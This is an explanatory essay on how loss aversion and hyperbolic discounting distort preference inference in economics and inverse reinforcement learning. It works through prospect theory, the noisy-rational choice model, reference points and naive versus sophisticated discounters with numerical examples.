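# Inferring what people prefer when loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting distort their choices

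## Why systematic errors corrupt preference inference

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists use purchases to forecast how people would respond to a new tax and whether it would leave them better off. Companies that run recommender systems use clicks, and developers of AI language models ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the replies. Because nobody chooses perfectly, all of these methods need an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is that people choose well apart from random mistakes.

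Loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting cause systematic errors, which push choices in the same direction each time. A loss-averse person weighs a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A person who discounts hyperbolically gives so much extra weight to near-term rewards that they may abandon an earlier plan when a temptation is close. These errors do not average out with more observations, and an analyst whose method doesn't account for them will mistake them for part of what the person wants.

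### Choices as evidence of a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour on observed choices, hoping to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). Utility had once meant an inner quantity of pleasure, which is harder to observe than purchases. Ten years later Samuelson wrote that the consumer, "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that a consistent pattern exists. Economists call this idea revealed preference.

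A shopper who buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more reveals a preference for x over y. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how economists turned this idea into a test. Samuelson's weak axiom rules out revealing a preference for x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer loops, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat addressed finite lists of purchases, which are what analysts actually have. His result, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a consumer who maximises an increasing utility function could have produced the list if and only if it contains no loop with a strict preference in it.

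Utility means less in this theorem than it did before Samuelson. It is a set of numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so a ranking alone doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Measuring these differences takes richer evidence, such as choices between lotteries or (as below) how often a person picks each option.

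Afriat's test can miss a consistent bias. Someone who gives in to the same temptation every day never creates a loop, so a utility function fits their choices, and it ranks the temptation highest. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends partly on what one takes preferences to be. The encyclopedia describes a long dispute between behaviourists, who hold that preferences are only patterns of choice, and mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. On the strict behaviourist view, a bias cannot make someone's choices differ from their preferences. Methods for correcting biases assume that it can, and they try to infer the underlying preference, which is the person's valuation of outcomes once the analyst has removed the effects that count as bias.

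### From single choices to behaviour over time

Buying a basket of groceries is a one-off choice. Driving across a city or finishing a degree takes a series of choices, each of which changes the options that come next, and here most of the vocabulary comes from machine learning. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation; in a one-off choice it is the same thing as utility. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the person can expect to collect afterwards, so a step that pays nothing today can still be the best one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Economists, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers, normally use "policy" for something a government does.)

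Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, define a planner as a function that takes a description of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The reward function represents what a person wants, and the planner includes their biases. An ideal planner returns the policy that collects the most reward. A short-sighted planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it may return a different policy for the same reward function.

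In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and an algorithm finds a good policy by trial and error. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the analyst observes behaviour, assumes a planner, and searches for the reward function that would have produced that behaviour. Economists had been doing much the same since the 1980s and called it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

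Analysts infer what people value because simply copying their behaviour is of little use once circumstances change. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its history gives almost no evidence of how drivers would behave under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust report that Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners value, then used those estimates to compute what owners would do under untried tax rates. Errors in the inferred values, or reward function, are serious because they affect predictions about situations where the analyst has no observations to check them against.

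### The noisy-rational model

An ideal planner always takes the best option. Real people in the same situation do different things on different days, and under a strict assumption of optimality a single stray choice would be enough to rule out the correct reward function. Analysts therefore allow for noise, nearly always with the same formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × value of a)

In words, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to the exponential of its value times α, the choice precision. At α = 0 the person chooses at random. As α grows, the person takes the best option more and more reliably. With only two options, what matters is the gap between their values:

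P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (value of a − value of b)))

The noisy-rational, or Boltzmann-rational, model of choice describes slips reasonably well. At α = 1, it predicts that people choose the better option 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, 88 percent if by 2, and more than 99 percent if by 5. A distracted shopper may well pick the slightly worse of two similar jams, but will hardly ever pick a much worse product by mistake.

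There are at least two ways to derive the formula. Economists add to each option's value a random amount that the chooser can see and the analyst cannot, such as the effect of a passing mood. If these amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the person always takes the option with the highest total, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. On this account the person makes no errors, and the choices look random only because the analyst can't see the added amounts.

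The other derivation goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of the other options. With a third option c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the exponential is the only increasing function that does so. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, builds on this argument and calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. He offers it as a principle for designing artificial agents, not as a finding about people, and notes that its central premise fails when some options resemble one another.

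The usual method of training language models on human comparisons also uses this formula. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically set the precision to the same value for every comparison, in effect assuming that people's errors are uniform noise with no systematic direction.

The trouble arises because, in both derivations, the formula gives the better option the higher probability whenever α is above zero. Anyone who uses the formula to infer preferences from choices must therefore conclude that a person most values whatever they choose most often.

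### Slips and biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An analyst who fits the noisy-rational model to this person's choices will conclude that they value smoking highly. The fitted model will correctly predict that they smoke each day, so the analyst could not tell from its predictions that the smoker wants to quit.

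Suppose someone would prefer not to smoke. If they smoked only occasionally, by mistake, smoke-free days would outnumber the others, and a long enough diary would reveal their preference. But if a craving leads them to smoke every morning, every entry contains the same error, so the diary doesn't reveal that preference, however long it is.

Rawat and Rust give a mathematical version of the point about prediction. If we define the reward for each choice as the logarithm of its observed probability and set the precision to 1, every situation has a total future value of exactly zero, so looking ahead makes no difference and the noisy-rational formula returns the observed probabilities. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, including the smoker's, so the fit is no evidence of what the person values.

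Treating errors as random noise also doesn't show which way to correct for them, because noise has no consistent direction. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, and conclude that the student wanted to finish earlier. An analyst who treats the error only as noise cannot rule out that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

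Allowing for a bias can reverse the inferred preference, even with very little data. Evans and colleagues considered an agent who goes out three times and ends up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. If the model leaves out time-inconsistency, the agent appears to prefer doughnuts, and the café visit is treated as noise. If the model includes temptation by nearby rewards, the probability that the agent prefers the café is 0.59. That is only slightly better than even, as expected from three observations, and it rises if the analyst starts out thinking it less likely that the agent's choices are very noisy.

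### A worked example

A numerical example shows the size of the damage. A person repeatedly chooses between a tempting option worth 8 now and a better option worth 10 in the next period. The person has a present bias of β = 0.7, so any reward not available immediately counts for only 0.7 of its value. There is no other discounting, and the choice precision, α, is 1. (Machine-learning papers often use β for choice precision.)

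At the moment of choice, the person values the better option at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the temptation, which is immediate, at its full 8. The temptation seems worth 1 more, so the person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. Without the bias, it would seem worth 2 less, and the probability would be 0.119.

Now an analyst comes along who knows that α = 1 but has never heard of present bias. The analyst sees the temptation chosen 73.1 percent of the time, takes the logarithm of the odds, log(0.731 / 0.269) = 1, and concludes that the tempting option is better by 1. In fact it is worse by 2. More data will not help:

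| Choices observed | Inferred advantage of the temptation | Approximate 95% interval | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.4 to 2.4 | −2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.56 to 1.44 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.96 to 1.04 | −2 |

The intervals assume that the observed share matches the expected one. The analyst is unsure which option is better after ten choices, but after ten thousand is almost certain that the worse option is better.

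Changing the precision α does not correct the error. Setting α to 2 would shrink the temptation's inferred advantage to 0.5, and setting it to 0.5 would double it to 2, but no positive α makes it negative. Even if the analyst knew the true values, 8 and 10, the best fit within the noisy-rational model would be α = 0, which predicts that the person chooses the temptation 50 percent of the time instead of the observed 73 percent.

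If a recommender system acts on the inferred values and always serves the temptation, the person gets 8 every time. Left alone, the person would have averaged about 8.54, because they would still have chosen the better option roughly one time in four. The recommender therefore leaves the person worse off, if we treat the present bias as an error and not as part of what the person cares about.

An analyst who knew the size of the bias could undo it. Taking the 8 as given, the analyst can infer from the observed odds that the discounted value of the later option is 1 less, or 7, and divide by β = 0.7 to recover the true value of 10. But an analyst who does not know β learns only that β times the later value is 7. A person with no bias who values the later option at 7 would behave the same way, and so would a person with β = 0.5 who values it at 14.

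Inferring preferences therefore involves two unknowns, a reward function and a planner, and the observed behaviour depends on both. Behaviour alone cannot separate them without further assumptions. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data. Rawat and Rust surveyed about four decades of work in two fields and found relatively little on how to infer rewards from people who are not fully rational.

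## How loss aversion distorts inferred preferences

Suppose someone turns down a bet with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, although it pays 25 on average. Perhaps extra money does little for them, or perhaps they don't trust that the odds are even. They might also value each extra unit of money equally and trust the odds, but give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Any of these could explain the refusal, but they lead to different advice about the person's next decision.

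Prospect theory puts all of them into one model. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into the version most researchers now use.

### The parts of prospect theory

In expected utility theory, which is older than prospect theory, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The outcomes are final states, such as total wealth. In prospect theory, the outcomes are changes from a reference point, often whatever the person has now. An employee who expected a bonus of 500 and gets 300 may count that as a gain of 300 compared with no bonus, or as a loss of 200 compared with the bonus they expected.

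A value function then turns each change x into a value:

v(x) = x^s for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^s for losses

The exponent s sets the curvature. When s is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the step from 10 to 20 matters more than the step from 1,010 to 1,020. The factor λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.

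Probabilities get a transformation too. Instead of p, the person uses a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of about 0.055, an even chance 0.42, and a 99 percent chance 0.91. People who weight probabilities this way overrate long shots and underrate near-certainties. For a bet with one gain and one loss, the total is the weight of the gain times its value plus the weight of the loss times its value. (Bets with more outcomes need extra bookkeeping, which the 1992 version added.)

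Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. The median exponent was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The median student treated a 5 percent chance of $100 as worth $14, an even chance as worth $36, and a 95 percent chance as worth $78. Curvature and probability weighting produce these values, and λ plays no part because none of the gambles contains a loss.

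Strictly, loss aversion is the kink in the value function at the reference point, where the slope changes. Since 1979, researchers have sometimes tested for it more loosely, by checking whether people refuse an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* objects that, under the 1992 version of prospect theory, this test can confuse loss aversion with other parts of the theory. With the median weights, an even chance of a gain gets 0.42 and an even chance of a loss gets 0.45, so a person with λ = 1, and therefore no kink, would still refuse the bet.

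A better test moves the whole gamble away from zero. The median student found an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 as good as an even chance of losing $50 or winning $112, so they needed $62 more in winnings to make up for a $30 larger loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that no outcome was a loss. The median student then needed only $29 more on the higher prize to make up for a $30 drop in the lower one. To fit both results, a smooth utility curve would have to bend very sharply and then straighten almost immediately.

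### One gamble, misread

To see what happens when an analyst leaves out the kink, suppose a person has λ = 2, values that are linear (s = 1), and no distortion of probabilities. An even chance of winning 200 or losing 100 has a value of ½ × 200 − ½ × 2 × 100 = 0, so this person is indifferent between taking the bet and declining it.

The analyst sees the indifference but assumes expected utility, and explains it with a utility function that bends. A common choice is constant absolute risk aversion:

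u(x) = 1 − exp(−c × x)

The larger c is, the more the curve bends. Indifference means that the average utility of the two outcomes equals u(0), which is zero, so

exp(−200c) + exp(100c) = 2

Substituting y = exp(100c) turns the equation into y³ − 2y² + 1 = 0, which factors into (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) = 0. The root y = 1 gives c = 0, where the curve is flat and meaningless. The other positive root is the golden ratio, 1.618, so c = ln(1.618)/100, or about 0.00481.

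The fit is perfect because there is one observation and one unknown, but it predicts choices about other bets poorly. Under this curve, no prize has a utility above 1, while a loss of 145 has a utility of −1.009. The analyst will therefore predict that the person refuses any bet with an even chance of losing 145, even if the prize is a million. The person would actually accept any prize above 290.

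The analyst's predictions can also be wrong for choices that involve no losses. For example, a person might choose between a sure 100 and an even chance of 250 or nothing. The fitted curve gives the sure amount a utility of 0.382 and the gamble 0.350, so the analyst predicts that the person will take the 100. But the person measures outcomes from zero, values the gamble at 125, and takes it.

At small stakes the error runs the other way:

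| Possible loss, at even odds | Gain the person requires | Gain the analyst predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 66 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 140 | 280 | 677 |
| 145 | 290 | no gain is enough |

Real answers resemble those in the middle column. To accept possible losses of $25, $50, $100 and $150, Tversky and Kahneman's median student required possible gains of $61, $101, $202 and $280. An analyst who fitted the curve to the third answer alone would have ruled out the fourth answer.

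Repeating the same bet would not expose the mistake because the curve already fits the choices, which is also why a longer diary did not help with the smoker. Varying the stakes would expose it, but an analyst working from records cannot choose the stakes people faced.

### Why a different curve does not help

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the problem affects every utility function in which each extra dollar matters less than the last, not just this formula. A slightly crude version of his argument starts with someone who maximises expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth.

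Turning down the bet means that gaining the next 11 dollars would add no more utility than losing the last 10 would take away. So the average dollar among those 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar among those 10. Since no dollar is worth more than the one before it, the top dollar in this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the bottom one.

The person would refuse the bet at any wealth, so the step repeats. Each further $21 multiplies the worth of a dollar by 10/11 or less, so for someone about $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1 percent of what it is now. Even an infinite prize is therefore worth at most 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231 of today's dollars.

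As wealth falls, the same factor makes each further dollar lost hurt more, so losing $168 lowers utility by at least 240 units. The person must therefore refuse any 50–50 bet that risks losing $168, however large the prize. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the figure to $100.

Nobody behaves like this, yet plenty of people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin's conclusion holds in a milder form even if, as defenders of expected utility reply, no sensible person would refuse that bet at every level of wealth. Under expected utility, someone who refuses it whenever their wealth is below $300,000 must, at $290,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. Loss aversion, which Rabin suggested as the real explanation, makes the small refusals easy to understand, because if the reference point moves with wealth, the kink in the utility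 function is always at the person's current wealth.

The argument requires known odds. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, examined the case of people who form their own probabilities and found that refusing one bet then implies only refusing bets that are more extreme and less desirable. A person who thinks the coin is unlucky can turn down the small bet without having an absurd utility function. This further complicates preference inference, because the analyst must also infer the person's beliefs.

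### Estimating with the bias and advising without it

If the size of the distortion is known, an analyst can in principle remove it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a two-stage method. The analyst first uses prospect theory, with published estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting, to infer people's utilities from their answers. The analyst then applies expected utility to those utilities to recommend a decision, leaving out loss aversion and probability weighting.

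Two standard ways of measuring utility give different answers, though under expected utility they should agree. In the probability equivalence method, the analyst fixes a sure outcome and asks what chance of something better would be just as good. In the certainty equivalence method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks what sure amount would be just as good.

For example, the person with λ = 2 has linear values, so if the utility of 0 is 0 and the utility of 1,000 is 1, the true utility of 500 is 0.5. An analyst asks what chance p of winning 1,000, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as a sure 500. The person treats the 500 as already in hand, so winning is a gain of 500 and losing is a loss of 500, which counts double. The two options are equally good when p × 500 = 2 × (1 − p) × 500, which gives p = 2/3. If the analyst assumes the person maximizes expected utility, they will record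 the utility of 500 as 0.67 instead of 0.5.

Now the analyst offers an even chance of 1,000 or nothing and asks for the equivalent sure amount. If the person counts everything as a gain from zero, they answer 500, and the analyst records its utility as 0.5. The analyst has now inferred two different utilities for the same sum from the same person.

The correction for the first method, when probability weighting plays no part, is

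utility = p / (p + λ × (1 − p))

With p = 2/3 and λ = 2 this gives 0.5, and the discrepancy disappears. If the person also distorts probabilities, decision weights replace p and 1 − p. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the full correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods in their experiment. This is good evidence that the method corrects the errors that made the two methods disagree, but weaker evidence that the resulting number is right, since two measurements can agree on a wrong value.

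The procedure rests on large assumptions. It takes expected utility as the standard for good decisions, so it treats loss aversion as a mistake to remove. Many people would dispute that premise, and observing choices cannot settle it. The procedure also assumes that the analyst knows where the reference point was. When there is no time to work through the answers with each person, which is the case the proposal was meant for, it applies the same published λ to everyone.

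### How large λ is

The estimate of 2.25 for λ comes from a study of 25 students. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles dating from 1992 to 2017 in economics, psychology, neuroscience and several other fields. They estimated a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that it lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

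That range describes how precisely the pooled estimates pin down the average λ, and the λ of an individual or a single study can fall well outside it. Other reviews have found different averages. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies of money gambles, and Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of how consumers choose brands (both reported in Healthcare Economist, 2024, *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*). Brown and colleagues also found that few features of a study's design were associated with substantially different averages, so an analyst cannot simply look up the λ that suits a given setting.

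Part of the variation in estimates of λ comes from the model's other assumptions. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to offset a possible loss of $100. That answer implies a λ of 2.02 if values are linear and probabilities undistorted, but about 1.72 with Tversky and Kahneman's median curvature and probability weights. A λ estimated under one set of assumptions therefore shouldn't be used in a model with different ones.

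How much does it matter if the analyst uses the wrong λ? Go back to the sure 500, whose true utility is 0.5, and suppose the analyst corrects everybody with λ = 2:

| Person's actual λ | Inferred utility, uncorrected | Inferred utility, corrected with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

For anyone whose λ is below about 1.41, correcting for loss aversion makes the inferred preferences less accurate than leaving the bias in. If Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's average is closer to the truth for money gambles, the typical person's λ is below that threshold.

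Measuring each person's loss aversion doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on the gambles used to measure it. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) ran four experiments in which people accepted or rejected 50-50 gambles. They varied the range of gains and losses that people saw, and estimated λ from the answers. In a later paper, *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, they write that they could find loss aversion, no loss aversion, or its reverse, depending on the range.

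Their explanation is that people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have seen. Suppose the gains on offer are spread evenly from 0 to 40 and the losses from 0 to 20. A loss of 20 is then the largest possible loss, while a gain of 20 is only halfway up the range of gains. Someone who judges purely by rank will want a gain of 40 to offset that loss, so the analyst will infer λ = 2. If the ranges are swapped, the same person will appear to have a λ of 0.5.

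In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and De Langhe (2021) object that the experiments estimated λ from different gambles in different conditions, so the estimates are not comparable and cannot show that loss aversion disappeared. Walasek and co-authors replied in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced* that the range does affect which gambles people accept, and they conclude that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

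The dispute matters a good deal for psychology because it concerns whether loss aversion is a stable trait. It matters less for an analyst who wants to correct for loss aversion with a λ estimated elsewhere, because a single value fixed in advance is unreliable whichever side is right. If the range effect is real, a λ measured in a laboratory describes how someone reacts to the laboratory's gambles, and may be wrong for the same person in a shop or on a trading app. If the critics are right, the person may have a stable λ, but the estimate still depends on which gambles the researcher chose.

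### Losses compared with what?

The examples above used different reference points. The person measured gains and losses from zero when choosing between a sure 100 and an even chance of 250 or nothing, but from 500 when choosing between a sure 500 and a chance of 1,000. Both offers have the same form, and nothing in them determines which reference point is right.

Suppose the person had measured gains and losses from the sure 100. The gamble would then be an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100, worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25, and the person would keep the 100. The analyst with the bent curve predicted the same choice, but for different reasons. The prize would have to reach 300 for the person to be indifferent between the gamble and the sure 100.

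Now suppose the analyst knows that λ = 2 but assumes that this person measures gains and losses from zero. With that starting point, the offer contains no losses, so λ can't explain why the prize has to be 300. Despite knowing the exact size of the bias, the analyst will conclude that 300 is worth only twice as much as 100 to this person, when it is worth three times as much.

The same thing happens without any risk. Someone who owns a concert ticket will sell it for 100 and no less. Values are linear, λ is 2, and the analyst knows both:

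| Reference point | How the person counts the sale | Inferred value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the ticket | Selling loses the ticket and gains 100 | 50 |
| None: the person simply compares the two | Neither side counts as a loss | 100 |
| Having sold it for 100 | Keeping it gains the ticket and loses 100 | 200 |

With the same price and the same λ, the highest inferred value is four times the lowest. In general, mistaking which side of a trade counts as the loss changes the inferred value by a factor of λ², which is 4 here and about 5 with the 1992 estimate.

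Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, define the reference point as what the person recently expected. They require those expectations to be rational, meaning that a person can expect to do only what they would choose to do given that expectation. People care about both the outcome itself and how it compares with what they expected. In the model, when nothing is uncertain, people choose whatever outcome they value most in itself. A ticket holder who had known all along that the sale would go through at 100 would fall in the middle row, and the analyst could take the price at face value.

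When outcomes are uncertain, the same person can value the same bet differently depending on what they expected. If the earlier bet, an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, comes as a surprise, the person compares both outcomes with zero. With λ = 2, the gain-loss part of the model then assigns a value of 0 to both accepting and refusing.

If the person was already expecting to take the bet, they compare each result with each result they might have had. Accepting now scores −75, because half the time the outcome is 300 better or worse than the expected one, and worse counts double. Refusing scores −150, because the person gives up an expected chance of winning 200. Accepting is now better by 75, although neither the bet nor the person's values have changed.

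The follow-up paper, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, predicts that people who expected to take a risk are less averse to it and to further risks. Its model also predicts that people dislike paying to insure against a risk that takes them by surprise, as in ordinary prospect theory, but are averse even to modest risks when they anticipated both the risk and the chance to insure. An analyst who compared two customers' insurance purchases could easily conclude that one was bold and the other timid, when they differed only in how much warning they had.

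Kőszegi and Rabin tie the reference point to expectations, which removes much of the analyst's freedom to choose whichever one best fits the data. The analyst then has to know what the person expected, or assume that the person forecast their own situation correctly. Purchase records show what a customer paid and what else was on the shelf, but seldom what the customer expected to pay.

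## How hyperbolic discounting distorts inferred preferences

To interpret a loss-averse customer's purchase, an analyst needs to know what price the customer expected. If the customer discounts hyperbolically, the analyst similarly needs to know how they expected to behave later. Someone who buys a gym membership in January probably plans to exercise, but what the purchase shows about their preferences depends on whether they do.

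### Three ways to discount

A discount function D(d) is the weight a person now gives to a reward d periods away. Three are in common use:

Exponential: D(d) = δ^d

Hyperbolic: D(d) = 1 / (1 + kd)

Present-biased: D(0) = 1, and D(d) = β × δ^d for every later period

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward's weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the early days shrink it by a larger proportion than later ones. With k = 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, but delaying it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its weight by only about 3 percent. The present-biased, or quasi-hyperbolic, version puts the whole extra drop between now and the next period. It approximates the hyperbola and, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes, is easier to work with mathematically.

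Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a choice between 100 and, a day later, 110:

| Discounting | 100 today or 110 tomorrow | 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 against 104.5: waits | 21.5 against 22.4: waits |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: takes the 100 | 3.23 against 3.44: waits |
| Present-biased, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 100 against 77: takes the 100 | 70 against 77: waits |

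The last two rows show a preference reversal, in which the person plans to wait for the 110 but changes their mind as day 30 approaches, although they have learned nothing new. An exponential discounter would take the 100 today only if their daily δ were below 0.909. They would then also choose the 100 a month ahead, and would value 100 a month away at less than 6 now. An analyst who sees only today's choice and assumes exponential discounting will therefore infer extreme impatience.

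The hyperbolic and present-biased functions can predict different choices. With k = 1, the hyperbolic discounter switches when the 100 is nine days away, while the present-biased person switches only when it is available immediately, so they would give opposite answers when it is five days away. Neither function describes people perfectly. According to *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, psychologists have found that the simple hyperbola works well for animals but needs extra parameters for humans. *Temptation* (2024) mentions people with β above 1, who favour the future over the present.

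Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent over time. A choice between rewards at two future dates depends on the ratio of their discount weights. Both dates get closer by the same number of days as time passes, so the choice is sure to stay the same only if each extra day of delay always multiplies the weight by the same number. A function with that property is exponential. With the hyperbola 1/(1 + delay in days), an extra day multiplies the weight by 31/32 when the reward is 30 days away and by 1/2 when it is available now.

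The result applies when people discount by distance from the present. Strotz contrasts this with caring about a particular date, such as wanting champagne on your birthday. A person who saves all year and spends everything in December may be giving in to temptation, or may have wanted to spend it then all along.

### Predicting one's own choices

A discount function does not by itself determine behaviour, because the value of a first step depends on the steps that follow, and a person whose preferences will change may not foresee those steps correctly. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) define three kinds of agent and prove limits on what an analyst can learn from watching them.

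A naive agent finds the plan that looks best today, takes the first step, and assumes that the rest will follow. At the next step, the agent plans again with new discount weights. A sophisticated agent predicts what they will do later and picks the best first step given that prediction. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it even when it no longer looks best.

In symbols, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. V(π, s′, n) is the total reward from s′ onwards under policy π, with weights that treat the first of those rewards as n periods away. The value Q of an action is then:

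Naive: Q = r(s, a) + the highest V(π, s′, 1) that any policy π could achieve

Sophisticated: Q = r(s, a) + V(π*, s′, 1), where π* is the policy the agent will really follow

Resolute, t periods into the plan: Q = D(t) × r(s, a) + the highest V(π, s′, t + 1) that any policy π could achieve

If chance affects what happens next, these become averages. (Skalse and Abate's printed formula for the resolute agent has no D(t) before the immediate reward, but without it the agent would abandon the plan in their own example.) In the sophisticated formula, Q and π* depend on each other, so we compute them by starting from the last choice, where there is no later behaviour to predict, and working backwards.

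All three agents behave identically under exponential discounting, so an analyst who assumes it never has to ask how well people predict their own behavior. Many real people are probably partially naive: they expect to be somewhat present-biased in the future, but less than they will be.

### A gym membership

In Skalse and Abate's example, a person first chooses between buying a gym membership, which has a utility of −1, and going home. If they buy it, they then choose between exercising, which has a utility of −16, and going home. Exercising gives them a utility of 30 one period later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1 now, 1/2 for the next period and 1/3 for the one after.

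At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. But after the purchase, the effort of exercising is immediate and the benefit is one period away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

Three agents with the same reward function and the same discount function can behave differently when offered a gym membership. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, even though it is tempted to go home. The naive agent buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

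Now suppose that these agents choose with some noise, with α = 1 in the noisy-rational formula, and that an analyst watches many of their choices. The analyst knows α, the cost of exercising and that going home is worth 0, but wrongly assumes exponential discounting with δ = 0.9. The analyst must infer what the membership is worth in itself and how large the benefit of exercise is:

| Agent | Buys | Exercises after buying | Inferred value of the membership itself | Inferred benefit of exercise |
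|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% | −0.8 | 20 |
| Naive | 73% | 27% | +1 | 16.7 |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1 | 16.7 |
| True values | | | −1 | 30 |

The values in the naive row come from working backward from the second decision. The agent exercises 27 percent of the time, so the analyst concludes that exercising is worse than going home by 1. Since −16 + 0.9 × benefit = −1, the benefit must be 16.7. Someone who discounts exponentially would have known in advance that exercising was not worthwhile, so it can't be their reason for buying. Yet the agent buys 73 percent of the time, as if buying were better by 1, so the analyst concludes that the membership itself is worth 1 to them, perhaps because they enjoy being a member.

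Changing δ doesn't help. With δ = 0.5, the analyst would get the benefit of exercise right but would still think the person likes owning a membership. A company that trusted this estimate would sell the person more memberships and not worry about whether they ever used them.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) point out in *Doing It Now or Later* that someone with time-consistent preferences never chooses an option that is worse at some moment and better at none. If a membership has no value of its own, buying one and going home is such an option, and choosing it would prove that the person is inconsistent. But the analyst is trying to infer what the membership is worth, and can always explain the purchase by assuming that its value is positive.

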